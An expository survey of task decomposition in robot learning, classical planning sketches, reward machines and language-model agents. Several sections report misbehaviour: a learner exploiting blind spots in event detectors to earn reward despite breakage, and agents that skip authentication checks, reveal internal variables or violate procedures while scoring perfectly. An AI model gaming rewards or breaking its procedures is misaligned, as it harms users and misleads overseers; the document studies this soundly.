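A recorded demonstration gives a learner more to work with than a reward does, because the run is already fixed and only the boundaries between steps are unknown. Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, trained agents on demonstrations that each came with a sketch. In their hardest tests, a simulated robot arm types a PIN on a number pad. A four-digit demonstration lasts about 200 time steps, and 200 time steps can be divided into four parts in C(199, 3) = 1,293,699 ways. Labelling every time step by hand picks out one of these, but writing the sketch is far less work because it only lists the four digits.

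One approach first chooses the cuts using connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a technique from speech recognition, and then trains a subpolicy on each piece. TACO does both at once by adjusting the subpolicies to maximise the total probability of the demonstrated actions, summed over every cut the sketch allows. A bad cut requires one subpolicy to take different actions in similar states, so it adds little to the sum.

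The program doesn't need to list the cuts one by one. Let α_t(*l*) be the total likelihood of the first *t* actions over all cuts that put step *t* under the *l*-th name. Then

α_t(*l*) = π_l(a_t | s_t) × [ α_{t−1}(*l*) × (1 − π_l(STOP | s_t)) + α_{t−1}(*l* − 1) × π_{l−1}(STOP | s_t) ]

The first term in the brackets covers cuts where the same subpolicy continues, and the second covers cuts where the previous one has just stopped. For a four-digit PIN, the program computes about 800 of these values instead of examining 1.3 million cuts.

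The table gives the percentage of steps in unseen demonstrations that each method assigned to the right name. For CTC, it shows the better of two networks. The last column shows results for subpolicies trained on full labels, with TACO's procedure used only to find the cuts.

| Environment | TACO | CTC | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation between coloured points | 95.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| Crafting | 95.6 | 57.1 | 99.4 |
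| Number pad, from joint positions | 98.9 | 31.4 | 98.7 |
| Number pad, from images | 99.0 | 84.6 | 98.2 |

Shiarlis and colleagues give a second set of figures for the number pad with joint positions, 99.8, 93.4 and 97.3. The lower figure for CTC fits better with their finding that it could not align these demonstrations and that its agents never completed a PIN.

Given enough demonstrations, TACO's agents performed about as well as those trained on full labels. On the number pad with joint positions, they outperformed the fully labelled agents when given 1,000 or more demonstrations, perhaps because training on many possible ways of dividing each demonstration reduces overfitting. In the navigation task, CTC labelled 89 per cent of the steps correctly, but a few misplaced boundaries were enough to make its agents perform poorly. The states just before and after a switch look alike but require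 different actions, so even a slightly misplaced boundary gives a subpolicy contradictory examples.

The demonstrations all came from software, either a hand-built controller or a trained agent. A human demonstrator might start moving towards the second digit while still releasing the first, and then there may be no single correct point at which to divide the two steps.

*PICO* (Rivera, Popek and colleagues, 2021) removed the sketch but gave the learner a library of subpolicies already trained on labelled data. The learner predicted each action as a weighted mixture of what the subpolicies would do, and labelled the step with the name of the most heavily weighted one. It labelled 96 per cent of steps correctly when a robot reached for a block, grasped it and lifted it, but only 65 per cent on the number pad. Many of the mistakes came at the start of a key press, before the arm's movement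 showed which key it was heading for, information that a sketch would have supplied.

PICO could also rebuild a missing subpolicy. Rivera and colleagues replaced one of the three block-handling subpolicies with an untrained network, and PICO still labelled about 96 per cent of steps correctly after training. They had to specify in advance how many subpolicies were missing.

The same paper reports that TACO scored 74 per cent on the block task and 47 per cent on the number pad, much lower than its inventors reported. Rivera and colleagues used the published TACO code, and one version of it failed to train on the number pad. TACO's near-perfect alignment may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

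Other methods find structure with fewer names or fewer tasks. *PLOTS* (2019) relies on repetition within a single task. One of its demonstrations has 67 steps and a sketch of 16 names, so there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ ways to divide it. Only nine of the names are different, however, so the program can look for segments that recur. *Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses a network with several levels of memory and places boundaries where control returns to a higher level. It works with or without a sketch, though the user may have to supply the number of subtasks. Without names, the results can be inconsistent. In the tests in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), this network produced between 391 and 500 different task trees in each setting. That paper's own method, which also uses no names, found more consistent trees.

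### Names that a model already understands

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, have changed the problem because they have learned from their training data what words such as "drawer" refer to. Renaming a step G0034 would therefore affect how they interpret it. Robotics researchers now use these models to label more demonstrations than would be practical by hand. The annotations in *PDRVLA* (2026) cover about 1.88 million episodes, or 20,101 hours. Some annotations came with the original data, and a model supplied the rest.

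These models still work better with a list of steps. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when it had to divide a video into subtasks in one go. It did better when it first listed the subtasks and then found the start and end of each, although the researchers judged this by inspection and give no accuracy figures.

*Cortex* (2026) describes a way to cut robot demonstrations when only the order of the names is known. A vision-language model makes rough cuts in a few reference episodes. For the others, a program looks for the cuts with the lowest total cost, which has three parts:

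- how poorly the images and movements in each segment match what is typical for its name;
- how far the segment's share of the run is from the expected share;
- how much the robot is moving at the boundary.

The researchers added the last two parts as assumptions to help choose among cuts. These assumptions are reasonable but can mislead. If a robot pauses halfway through pouring, a cut at that point scores better even though the pouring isn't finished.

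Even a model that understands the words needs a convention about where a step ends. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) counts grasping an object, carrying it and releasing it as one subtask, and starts a new one only when the object or the type of action changes, or after a sustained pause. *AC-VLA* (2026) uses the opening and closing of the gripper to separate steps such as picking and placing. Moving a cup to a shelf can therefore be one step in the first dataset and two in the second. Both are valid, but a robot would learn a different stopping point from each.

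Some researchers now write down the definitions that policy sketches leave out. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines each label by its pattern of contact, its motion, its physical effect and the condition that ends it. "Flip", for example, means turning an object over, while "rotate" means changing its orientation without turning it over. People also still check or make the labels. For *ActMem* (2026), a model labelled the real-robot recordings with phrases from a fixed list, and the researchers spot-checked the results. For *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), researchers segmented every demonstration by hand, then used a program to look for gaps and overlaps.

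A good label can tell a robot which stage of a task it has reached, which a single image often doesn't show. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a robot that folded T-shirts without being told the current subtask went back to flattening in 5 of 10 trials, usually by grabbing a shirt it had already folded or put away.

However, a robot may learn to ignore the words if the scene alone predicts what to do. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests this with scenes in which the robot has seen 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. When asked for an alternative, the robot may do the familiar task instead. As a remedy, *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) trains on pairs of demonstrations that show opposite choices in the same scene. The plan then influenced the robot's actions much more, but not equally for every command.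 When the robot grasped the object, it took it to the right bowl 97 per cent of the time for one command and 67 per cent for the other.

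## What changes when subgoals are stated as conditions that can be tested?

A step name such as "get wood" doesn't define when the step is finished, so a learner or an annotator has to decide. In a planning sketch, the author writes tests instead of step names. Each test compares two states of the world, and any state that passes a test is a subgoal.

### Features and rules

A *feature* is a function that gives each state either a truth value or a whole number from zero upwards. In Bonet and Geffner's main example, Delivery, a robot on a grid carries packages to a target cell, one at a time. They use four features:

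- H, whether the robot is holding a package;
- *p*, the distance to the nearest undelivered package, or 0 if the robot is holding one or none remain;
- *t*, the distance to the target cell;
- *u*, the number of undelivered packages.

A rule has the form C → E. C lists conditions that must hold now, and E lists how the features must have changed when the robot reaches the subgoal. Two rules are enough for Delivery:

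pick up: {¬H} → {H, *p*?, *t*?}

deliver: {*u* > 0} → {*u*↓, H?, *p*?, *t*?}

A question mark means that the feature may change in any way, and a downward arrow means that it must decrease. A feature that E leaves out must keep its value. The pick-up rule leaves out *u*, so *u* must stay the same. Just after a delivery, the nearest package is the one the robot has put down, but picking it up again would raise *u*, so the result doesn't count as a subgoal.

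Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2021), in *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains*, call a sketch *well-formed* if its features distinguish goal states from all others, as *u* = 0 does here, and its rules *terminate*, meaning they can't produce an endless chain of subgoals. The rules would not terminate if one of them made putting down a package a subgoal, because the robot could then lift and drop the same package for ever.

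An algorithm called Sieve looks for such loops in the rules, without considering the domain. It searches for numbers that some rule lowers and no rule can raise. In the two-rule sketch, *u* is such a number, so the robot can deliver only a finite number of times. Between deliveries it can pick up only once, because only the delivery rule makes H false.

### Width

The rules define subgoals but not how to reach them, so the planner has to search for a way. *Width* measures how hard that search is. The simplest procedure, IW(1), explores states in order of their distance from the start and discards any state that contains no new fact. IW(2) also keeps a state if it contains a new pair of facts, and in general IW(*k*) keeps any state that contains a new set of at most *k* facts. If a problem has width *k*, IW(*k*) always finds a shortest plan. Problems that take at most one step have width 0.

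Picking up a package has width 1, because each step of a shortest route puts the robot in a cell the search has not reached before. Fetching and delivering a package has width 2. On the way to the target, the robot crosses cells that the search has already reached without the package, so IW(1) discards those states. IW(2) keeps them because being in one of those cells and holding the package is a new pair of facts.

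With *N* possible facts, IW(*k*) expands at most *N*^*k* states. A problem with ten packages on a 5-by-5 grid has 286 possible facts: 25 about the robot's position, 250 about packages lying in cells, 10 about which package the robot holds and 1 for an empty gripper. IW(1) therefore expands at most 286 states and IW(2) at most 286² = 81,796, out of about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ states in the whole problem.

Many planning problems have a small width if the goal is a single fact. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* cites a test on 37,921 such problems, in which IW(2) solved more than 88 per cent. Goals with several parts are harder. If the goal is to deliver every package, for example, the width grows with the number of packages, because the search has to keep track of which ones have been delivered. A sketch can divide such a goal into subproblems of small width.

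### From an empty sketch to a complete policy

SIW_R, the procedure that uses a sketch, runs an IW search from the current state until it reaches a state that satisfies the final goal or passes one of the rules. It then searches again from that state and never backtracks. The width of a sketch is the largest width among the subproblems that can arise in this way. The table gives Bonet and Geffner's results for five sketches of the Delivery domain.

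| Rules in the sketch | Width with one package | Width with any number of packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Unbounded |
| Pick up | 1 | Unbounded |
| Deliver | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up, deliver | 1 | 1 |
| Pick up, deliver, move towards a package, move towards the target | 0 | 0 |

The pick-up rule alone splits a one-package problem into two easier halves, but it doesn't help with many packages because it never makes a delivery a subgoal. The delivery rule separates the packages from one another. With both rules, ten packages take 20 searches of at most 286 states each, or at most 5,720 states in all.

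The last row adds two more rules:

move towards a package: {¬H, *p* > 0} → {*p*↓, *t*?}

move towards the target: {H, *t* > 0} → {*t*↓, *p*?}

A subgoal is now always one step away, so the planner no longer needs to search and the sketch is a complete policy. Bonet and Geffner prove that, in general, a set of rules is a sketch of width zero exactly when it is a policy that solves every problem in the class.

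Even this policy leaves some choices open. If the package is three columns and two rows away, the policy permits all 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 shortest routes. The rules in the two-rule sketch test only where the robot ends up, so they permit any route, and the search picks a short one.

### What the guarantee covers

If a sketch terminates and its width is at most *k* for a whole class of problems, SIW_R solves every problem in the class in polynomial time. When SIW_R follows a terminating sketch, it can't return to the same combination of feature values. If the sketch has ℓ numerical features, each with at most about *N* values, there are on the order of *N*^ℓ combinations. That limits the number of searches, and each search takes polynomial time for a fixed *k*. HTNs in general have no comparable guarantee, because no program can always decide whether they permit a plan.

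A small width is not enough. Bonet and Geffner give a policy with four true-or-false features for the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Every subgoal is one move away, but *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. Four features have only 16 combinations, so the combinations must repeat and the proof doesn't apply.

A program can check termination, though the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. The width bound must hold for every problem in the class, so somebody has to prove it.

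### Hand-written and learned sketches

In 2021, Drexler and colleagues wrote sketches for seven domains from planning competitions and proved a bound on the width of each. Four have width 1 (Childsnack, Driverlog, Grid and TPP) and three have width 2 (Barman, Floortile and Schedule). With these sketches, the planner solved all 285 test problems. Without them, the same kind of search, which tries to achieve one more part of the goal each time, solved 82. LAMA, a strong general-purpose planner, solved 253.

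The rules in a sketch can specify which subgoal to achieve first. In Childsnack, the task is to serve sandwiches to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. A planner that serves whichever child is easiest may give gluten-free sandwiches to children who don't need them and run out, so the sketch makes serving the allergic children the first subgoal. For Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain, a sketch with four rules is enough, whereas an HTN has 10 compound tasks and 22 methods. Drexler and colleagues warn that such comparisons of size are not well defined. The HTN also contains instructions for mixing the drinks, which the sketch leaves to the search.

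A short sketch can rely on features that encode a lot of knowledge. The sketch for Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can't drive over painted tiles, has a single rule, which is to paint another tile while keeping feature *v* true. But *v* is true only in states from which the robots can still finish, and a person had to work out how to test for that. In the extreme case, a feature that gave the exact distance to the goal would make every domain trivial, because one rule to reduce that distance would be enough. Drexler and colleagues therefore allow only features that take little computation.

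A program can also learn the rules. In *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*, Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022) give a logic solver a domain, some small problems and a width limit, and it looks for the simplest sketch that fits. Across nine domains, it found sketches of width 0 in six, width 1 in all nine and width 2 in eight. The width-1 sketches solved all 270 larger test problems, compared with 218 for LAMA. The learner checks its sketches only on the training problems, so the researchers proved separately that several of the sketches work for the whole domain.

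One learned sketch shows how a correct rule can permit unwanted behaviour. The goal in the Blocks-clear domain is to uncover a particular block. The width-0 sketch allows the robot to unstack blocks from any tower, even one unrelated to the goal, until that block is clear. Its plans were about three times as long as those of the general-purpose planners.

*Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) points out that the 2022 learner has to generate every state of its training problems, which rules out large ones. Aichmüller and Geffner (2024), in *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the solver by training a neural network to choose the subgoals. For Delivery with *N* packages, the network chose 2*N* subgoals at width 1 and *N* at width 2, the same numbers as the hand-written sketches. But the network doesn't output rules, so people have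 to infer its subgoals from its behaviour, and there is no formal guarantee that it will reach the goal. Training minimised the number of subgoals without counting the steps between them, which gave the network no reason to prefer a nearby package to a distant one.

The most recent work in this line, *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to write the rules. It starts from complete policies and adds a *choose* rule for decisions that need trial and error. An ordinary rule must lead to the goal whichever permitted option the planner takes, whereas a choose rule needs only one option that works, which the planner finds by backtracking. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, pushing the wrong box can leave it stuck for good, so the choice of box needs a choose rule. Each rule therefore shows whether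 *every* refinement must work or only *some* refinement, a distinction that an HTN leaves implicit.

The language model proposes policies, an adversary looks for problems they fail on, and a program certifies that they terminate. Policies learned this way solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, most in less than a second, and solved more than the LAMA planner did. But an option still counts as working if it leads to the goal, whatever else happens on the way.

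### A delivery that breaks a vase

Suppose the robot and a package are in the same row, three moves apart, with a vase on a cell between them. Driving over that cell breaks the vase, and going round it takes five moves. Both routes end with the robot holding the package, so both satisfy the pick-up rule. Since the search returns a shortest route, the robot breaks the vase every time. It then delivers the package, so the sketch's guarantee still holds.

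The author could add a feature *b* that counts broken objects and leave it out of both rules. A state in which *b* has risen would then no longer be a subgoal. Drexler and colleagues do the same in Schedule, a domain about machining and painting objects. Some work steps are impossible on a hot object, so they define a feature that counts hot objects and leave it out of every rule.

This protects the vase on the way to the package, but not always afterwards, because SIW_R also stops at any state that satisfies the final goal, even if that state passes no rule. If this is the last package, the robot can break a second vase on the way to the target, unless the goal itself requires the vases to be intact. The same exception would let a traveller hitchhike to San Francisco under a sketch whose first subgoal is to hold a ticket. Hitchhiking takes one step, so the search would reach the final goal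 before it found a way to buy a ticket.

The rules also compare only the start and end of each stretch, so a robot that could break the vase and mend it before picking up the package would leave *b* unchanged.

Requiring the vase to be intact also makes the search harder, raising the width of the pick-up problem from 1 to 2. The search first reaches the cells beyond the vase by driving over it, so IW(1) discards the later states in which the robot has gone round. IW(2) keeps them, because being in one of those cells with the vase intact is a new pair of facts. As with the borrowed car, a precondition on the action is the stronger repair. If the robot could not drive into the vase's cell, the width would stay at 1 and the robot would have to avoid the vase on every stretch, including the last.

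### Tests on the whole path

A *reward machine* can record what happens between subgoals. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for reinforcement learning in 2018. Each has a few states of its own and moves between them when certain events occur in the world. Each move can give the agent a reward. Programs called *event detectors* report the events.

The following machine covers the delivery of one package. If a breakage coincides with another event, the breakage takes priority.

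| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot picks up the package | Carrying | 0 |
| Start | Something breaks | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | Package arrives at the target | Done | 1 |
| Carrying | Something breaks | Failed | 0 |

The machine moves from Start to Carrying when the robot picks up the package, and from Carrying to Done when the robot delivers it. If no listed event occurs, the machine stays in its current state. Done and Failed have no exits, so the machine stays in Failed even if the broken vase is mended. The robot chooses its actions based on both the world's state and the machine's, since the right move in a given cell depends on whether it has the package. The machine's reward depends on the route as well as on how a subtask ends, whereas a pseudo-reward depends only on the ending.

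A designer can also write the task as a formula in *temporal logic*, which has symbols for "at some point" (F) and "always" (G):

F(pick up ∧ F deliver) ∧ G ¬break

A formula can require that the robot pick up the package and later deliver it, and that nothing break during the run. A program can translate such formulas into machines like the one above. Bonet and Geffner see a close relation between reward machines and sketches, but a machine encodes an explicit order of events, while a sketch encodes subgoals that are implicit in the final goal. Sketches also come with a test for endless loops and a theory of where to divide a problem.

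How strictly a formula restricts the path depends on how the agent uses it. Some planners, such as TLPlan and TALplanner, check formulas during the search and discard every path that violates one. A learner with a reward machine only compares expected rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a route close to the vase is two steps shorter than the safe one, but the agent breaks the vase on one trip in ten. If a guaranteed delivery by the short route is worth 1, the risky trip is worth 0.9 and the safe one 0.9² = 0.81, so the learner takes the risky route. Changing the reward for entering Failed from 0 to −1 would reduce the value of the risky trip to at most 0.8, and the learner would choose the safe route.

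### When the event detectors are wrong

The machine responds to what its detectors report, which may differ from what happened. If the detector misses a breakage, the machine stays in Carrying and gives the full reward on delivery. In the example where the direct route always breaks the vase and the way round takes two extra steps, a learner with γ = 0.9 drives over the vase if the detector misses more than 81 per cent of breakages. Misses tend to cluster, so even a detector that is accurate overall can exceed that rate in some places. A camera that can't see one corner of the room misses every breakage there, and a learner that tries many routes is likely to find that routes through that corner earn the most reward.

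False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a breakage in 1 per cent of steps, independently each time. Over a 50-step delivery, the chance of no false alarm is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so nearly four in ten faultless deliveries end in Failed. This creates an incentive for the learner to take a shorter, less careful route, because each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm.

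A single detection error can also leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of a run. If the detector misses the robot picking up the package, the machine stays in Start. The robot can then carry the package to the target without breaking anything and receive no reward, because Start has no transition for a delivery. To earn the reward, it would have to pick the package up again and deliver it a second time.

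## Do language-model agents follow the task structure they are given?

An HTN planner can return only plans that its methods produce. A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools. The model usually receives its procedure as text, but it can take any action the tools allow, whether or not the procedure includes it.

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to arrange travel. The procedure is to confirm the dates with the employee, check the budget and then book a ticket. The agent might book the right train without checking the budget. Or it might follow all three steps but book a train that arrives after the employee's meeting. A test that checks only whether the agent booked a valid ticket would miss both mistakes.

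### When dividing a task improves success

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divides the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, as finely as possible. Its system, MAKER, calls a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, and both go into the next prompt.

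MAKER settles each move by voting. It asks the model the same question repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, then

P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a system without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With *k* = 3, the value MAKER used, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 99.9 per cent. MAKER made no mistakes. In earlier experiments, language models that had to write out the whole solution rarely solved puzzles with more than five or six disks.

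The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because such answers are wrong more often and their mistakes tend to fall on the same moves.

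This experiment measures only capability. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a step, and their strategy allows exactly one move in each position, so the only permitted plan is the intended one. Most tasks permit more than one plan, and voting then favours whatever the model does most often. If a model buys a bus ticket in 40 per cent of its attempts and skips the purchase in the rest, the formula with *k* = 3 gives a 23 per cent chance that the vote favours buying.

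*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of five agents that carries out tasks on a phone. A language model acts as the planner and turns the request into an ordered list of subgoals. A decision agent works through them, choosing actions and reporting when each subgoal is complete. The other three agents review those reports, read the screen, and turn decisions into taps and typing. Before the system stops, a further check compares each requirement in the request with evidence from the device. The published scores come from the benchmark's own program, which checks the phone's final state to determine success.

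The researchers compared this system with two single agents, one with the same supporting mechanisms, such as reading typed text back from the screen, and one with none of them. They used 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, and 62 short exercises with simple web controls.

| Tasks | Five agents | One agent with the same mechanisms | One agent without them |
|---|---|---|---|
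| AndroidWorld | 79.4% | 53.3% | 41.7% |
| Short web exercises | 70.2% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

On AndroidWorld, removing the decomposition cut success by 26.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.7 to 35.6. On the short exercises, the single agent did 8.1 points better, but this difference was not statistically significant. The single agent cost 38 cents per task instead of 63.

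"Decomposition" here covers both the list of subgoals and the division of work among five agents. The single agent had neither, so we can't credit the 26 points to the subgoals alone. Another result suggests that writing the subgoals was not the hard part. Success hardly changed when Favreau and colleagues replaced every agent except the decision agent with a much smaller model, but it fell to 10 per cent when the decision agent was a small model too.

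The subgoals probably helped some agents keep their place in long tasks, but this can't explain the whole gain. The agent without supporting mechanisms failed 105 of its 180 runs, and the researchers attributed only 10 of these failures to losing track of completed steps. They attributed 31 to errors in reading the screen or finding the right control, and 20 to repeating the same failed action.

Favreau and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the system, later improved it to an average success rate of 98.0 per cent on new versions of all 116 AndroidWorld tasks. They did not repeat the comparison with a single agent, so nobody knows how much of the 26-point advantage remains. The results also measure only capability, because the benchmark defines success by the final state, as classical planning does. An agent that ignores its subgoals and reaches that state another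 way still gets full marks.

### Keeping to a written procedure

Many businesses already have task structures called *standard operating procedures*, documents that tell staff which steps to take and in what order. These are looser than HTN methods. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) quotes a real procedure for registering patients that requires staff to verify insurance at two different points. The procedure doesn't explain how to do this or why they must do it twice, so an agent has to guess what an experienced clerk may already know.

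Nandi and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,811 tasks in ten industries, including patient registration, aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. A language model drafted the tasks' procedures, tools and test data, and people checked them. The researchers then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant background or tools that looked useful but weren't needed. An agent that called tools directly completed 27 per cent of the tasks on average, and one that alternated between written reasoning and actions completed 48 per cent. When the agents had many more tools than a task required, they called a wrong one nearly every time.

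These scores date from June 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. They are success rates, so they don't show whether an agent failed because it departed from the procedure or because it made some other mistake while following it. Other benchmarks measure adherence to the procedure more directly. *SOPBench* (2025), a separate project with a similar name, has 663 cases in five domains that test whether agents respect routines and constraints when they use tools. *SOP-Agent* (2025) covers customer service in five industries, with ten procedures for each, and one of its measures counts a run as successful only if the agent's tool calls match the prescribed ones.

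An agent can score perfectly on outcomes while violating the procedure it was given. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) re-examined runs from τ², a benchmark for conversational agents that scores the final state of a database and the agent's final message. In 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score (83 per cent), Claude 3.5 Sonnet violated the procedure at least once. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such a result a *corrupt success* if the agent violated a mandatory constraint, and proposes that evaluators stop counting it as a success.

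The 83 per cent should be read with caution because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model and not all the violations were serious. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent sent the user a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the rules prohibited but which usually did not harm the outcome. A company might have a technical reason for this rule, but it would probably mind much more if an agent changed a booking without asking the customer to confirm. Counting each of these as one violation shows how often the agent left the permitted set, but not how often it did something the rule's author would object to.

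In the same study, adherence was only loosely related to success. The study scored each run on how well the agent followed the rules for its output, then tested whether low scores identified failed runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, the score would identify the failed one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

*PRISM* (2026) evaluated 35 business agents and found that four kinds of violation accounted for most of the faults in production.

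| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Skipping a tool call | The agent starts on a customer's request without running the authentication check |
| Ignoring a rule | The agent reveals the names of internal variables |
| Changing the order | The agent asks why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether they can |
| Collapsing several steps | The agent passes the customer to a human without trying the self-service steps |

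According to *PRISM*, the model in these cases has the knowledge it needs but doesn't carry out the procedure. Clearer instructions may therefore not be enough. A precondition is a stronger repair for the skipped authentication check, as it was for the borrowed car. If the software opens an account only after the check has succeeded, the agent can't skip the check. Asking a question too early is harder to prevent this way, because an agent can usually message the customer at any time.

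Agents also add actions, and written procedures often don't specify whether this is allowed. In standard HTN planning, a plan is invalid if it contains an action that no method calls for, but HTN planning with task insertion allows such actions. Suppose a refund procedure tells an agent to check the receipt and return the money. The agent might also look up the customer's address or offer a discount on the next purchase. A manager would probably accept the first addition and object to the second.

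Violations are hard to find even with a full record of what an agent did. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the responses and records for a set of written procedures, such as missing steps, wrong branches, changed order and extra actions. Language models acting as judges missed many of the faults, whether they saw only the final answer or the agent's steps as well.

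Singh and colleagues' program first works out which obligations apply to a particular request, because a step may be compulsory for one customer and irrelevant for another. It then checks these obligations against the evidence. The program located every planted fault when the researchers gave it correct descriptions of the required and actual steps, which shows that the matching works once someone has stated correctly what the procedure requires. When a language model had to extract these descriptions, the program kept much of its accuracy, but the results depended on how the researchers calibrated it. The researchers describe the program as a way to make adherence open to audit, not as a guarantee of compliance.

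### Serving the original request

An agent that receives only its own subtask may do it well and still spoil the whole job. If the user asks for a two-page report, an agent told only to summarise some research for it may write a good summary that runs to ten pages. One remedy is to include the original request with every subtask.

In *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a language model divides an everyday office or household request into at most six subtasks, which the system carries out in order. The prompt for each subtask includes the original request "for reference only", with an instruction to complete only that subtask. Later subtasks also receive the earlier ones' answers and files, but not a full record of the work. When all the subtasks are finished, the system assembles the result, and a language model compares it with the original request. If something is missing,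 the system tries to repair that part.

In one example, the user wanted to change a slide presentation about the language of flowers, using text from Wikipedia and a new photograph. The subtask that collected the material succeeded, but the one that edited the slides failed with a file error. The final check found that the presentation was missing, and the repair step produced it. ChatHTN's verifiers would also have caught this if the finished presentation had been declared as an effect. The final check doesn't need that declaration, but it relies on a language model's judgement.

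Zheng and colleagues tested four versions of the system on 104 tasks. Another language model scored the results against lists of specific requirements, with a maximum score of 1.

| Version | Average score | Tasks with full marks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtasks and no final check | 0.771 | 52 | 27.6 minutes |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 54 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 51 | 29.7 minutes |
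| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 53.6 minutes |

Checking the result against the request raised the average as much as dividing up the task did, but it added about 2 minutes, while dividing the task added more than 10. The full version had the best average, but the version with only the final check beat it on 17 tasks. No version divided the task without giving each subtask the original request, so the comparison doesn't show whether including the request made a difference.

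The final check is also a weak guarantee. In the full version, 95 of the 104 results passed on the first attempt, but only 58 tasks earned full marks, so at least 37 results passed the check without meeting all of the benchmark's requirements. This is partly by design, since the checking model is prompted to overlook minor formatting differences and reject only serious omissions. The system repaired six of the nine results that failed.

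The benchmark's scores are judgements about what the user wanted. When Zheng and colleagues had to replace the language model that did the scoring, they used the new one to rescore an earlier set of results, and the average fell by 3.12 percentage points, about as much as subtasks had added. In one case, the old model accepted "IEEE Fellow" as a researcher's title but the new one required the full formal version, though a user might have been happy with either.

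A program that grades an agent by inspecting the final state still applies one interpretation of the request. One AndroidWorld task asks for the first calendar event after a certain time, and an agent can pass only if it counts an event that starts at exactly that time. Favreau and colleagues gave their agents a general rule to include such borderline items unless the request says "strictly". This convention is reasonable and suits the benchmark, but some users mean "after" to exclude the stated time, so a perfect score on the task shows that the agent interpreted the request as the test's writer did, which may not be what a given user meant.

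### How well language models write hierarchies

In *OneDayAgent* and the phone system, language models both write and carry out the subtasks. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve answers by using more computation, compares subtasks written by models with subtasks written by people. A person's list makes the process more predictable and can include checks for known weaknesses, but it can't adapt to an unusual request. A model can adapt its list, but may leave out a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one. Many systems therefore have a person set the outline and a model fill in the details.

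Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested a related skill. They gave GPT-4o a detailed planning model and asked for a simpler one that served a stated purpose. For example, the detailed model might have separate actions for entering a username and a password, which the simpler model should combine into a single login action. GPT-4o attempted each of 35 examples five times. Planning software checked for errors, and human experts judged how many of the necessary changes GPT-4o had made correctly. The table shows the experts' average scores for each kind of example. The first row uses results from prompts without a worked example, and the other rows use results from prompts with one.

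| What the model had to do | Example | Necessary changes made correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a detail | Leave the view out of a hotel booking | Almost 100% |
| Merge alternative actions | Book a hotel or an Airbnb → book accommodation | 97% |
| Merge a sequence of actions | Enter username, enter password → log in | 80% |
| Merge alternative sequences | Prepare and give a workshop on campus or online → deliver a workshop | 61% |

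GPT-4o usually merged the actions correctly but had more trouble with the facts that describe their results. When several conditions had to become one, it often kept too many of them. It sometimes used the word "or" in a precondition, although the prompt prohibited this. Its explanation did not always match the model it had produced. It also gave some actions misleading names. When asked to combine ordering food and cooking, it sometimes called the new action "eat", which neither of the original actions involves.

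These results measure only capability, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The task was also easier than writing an HTN, because GPT-4o had to produce the high-level actions with their preconditions and effects, but not the mapping that shows how to carry out each action, which corresponds to an HTN's methods. Banihashemi and colleagues did not formally verify that the simpler models were sound abstractions of the detailed ones, so a plan that works in a simpler model may have no executable refinement in the detailed one.

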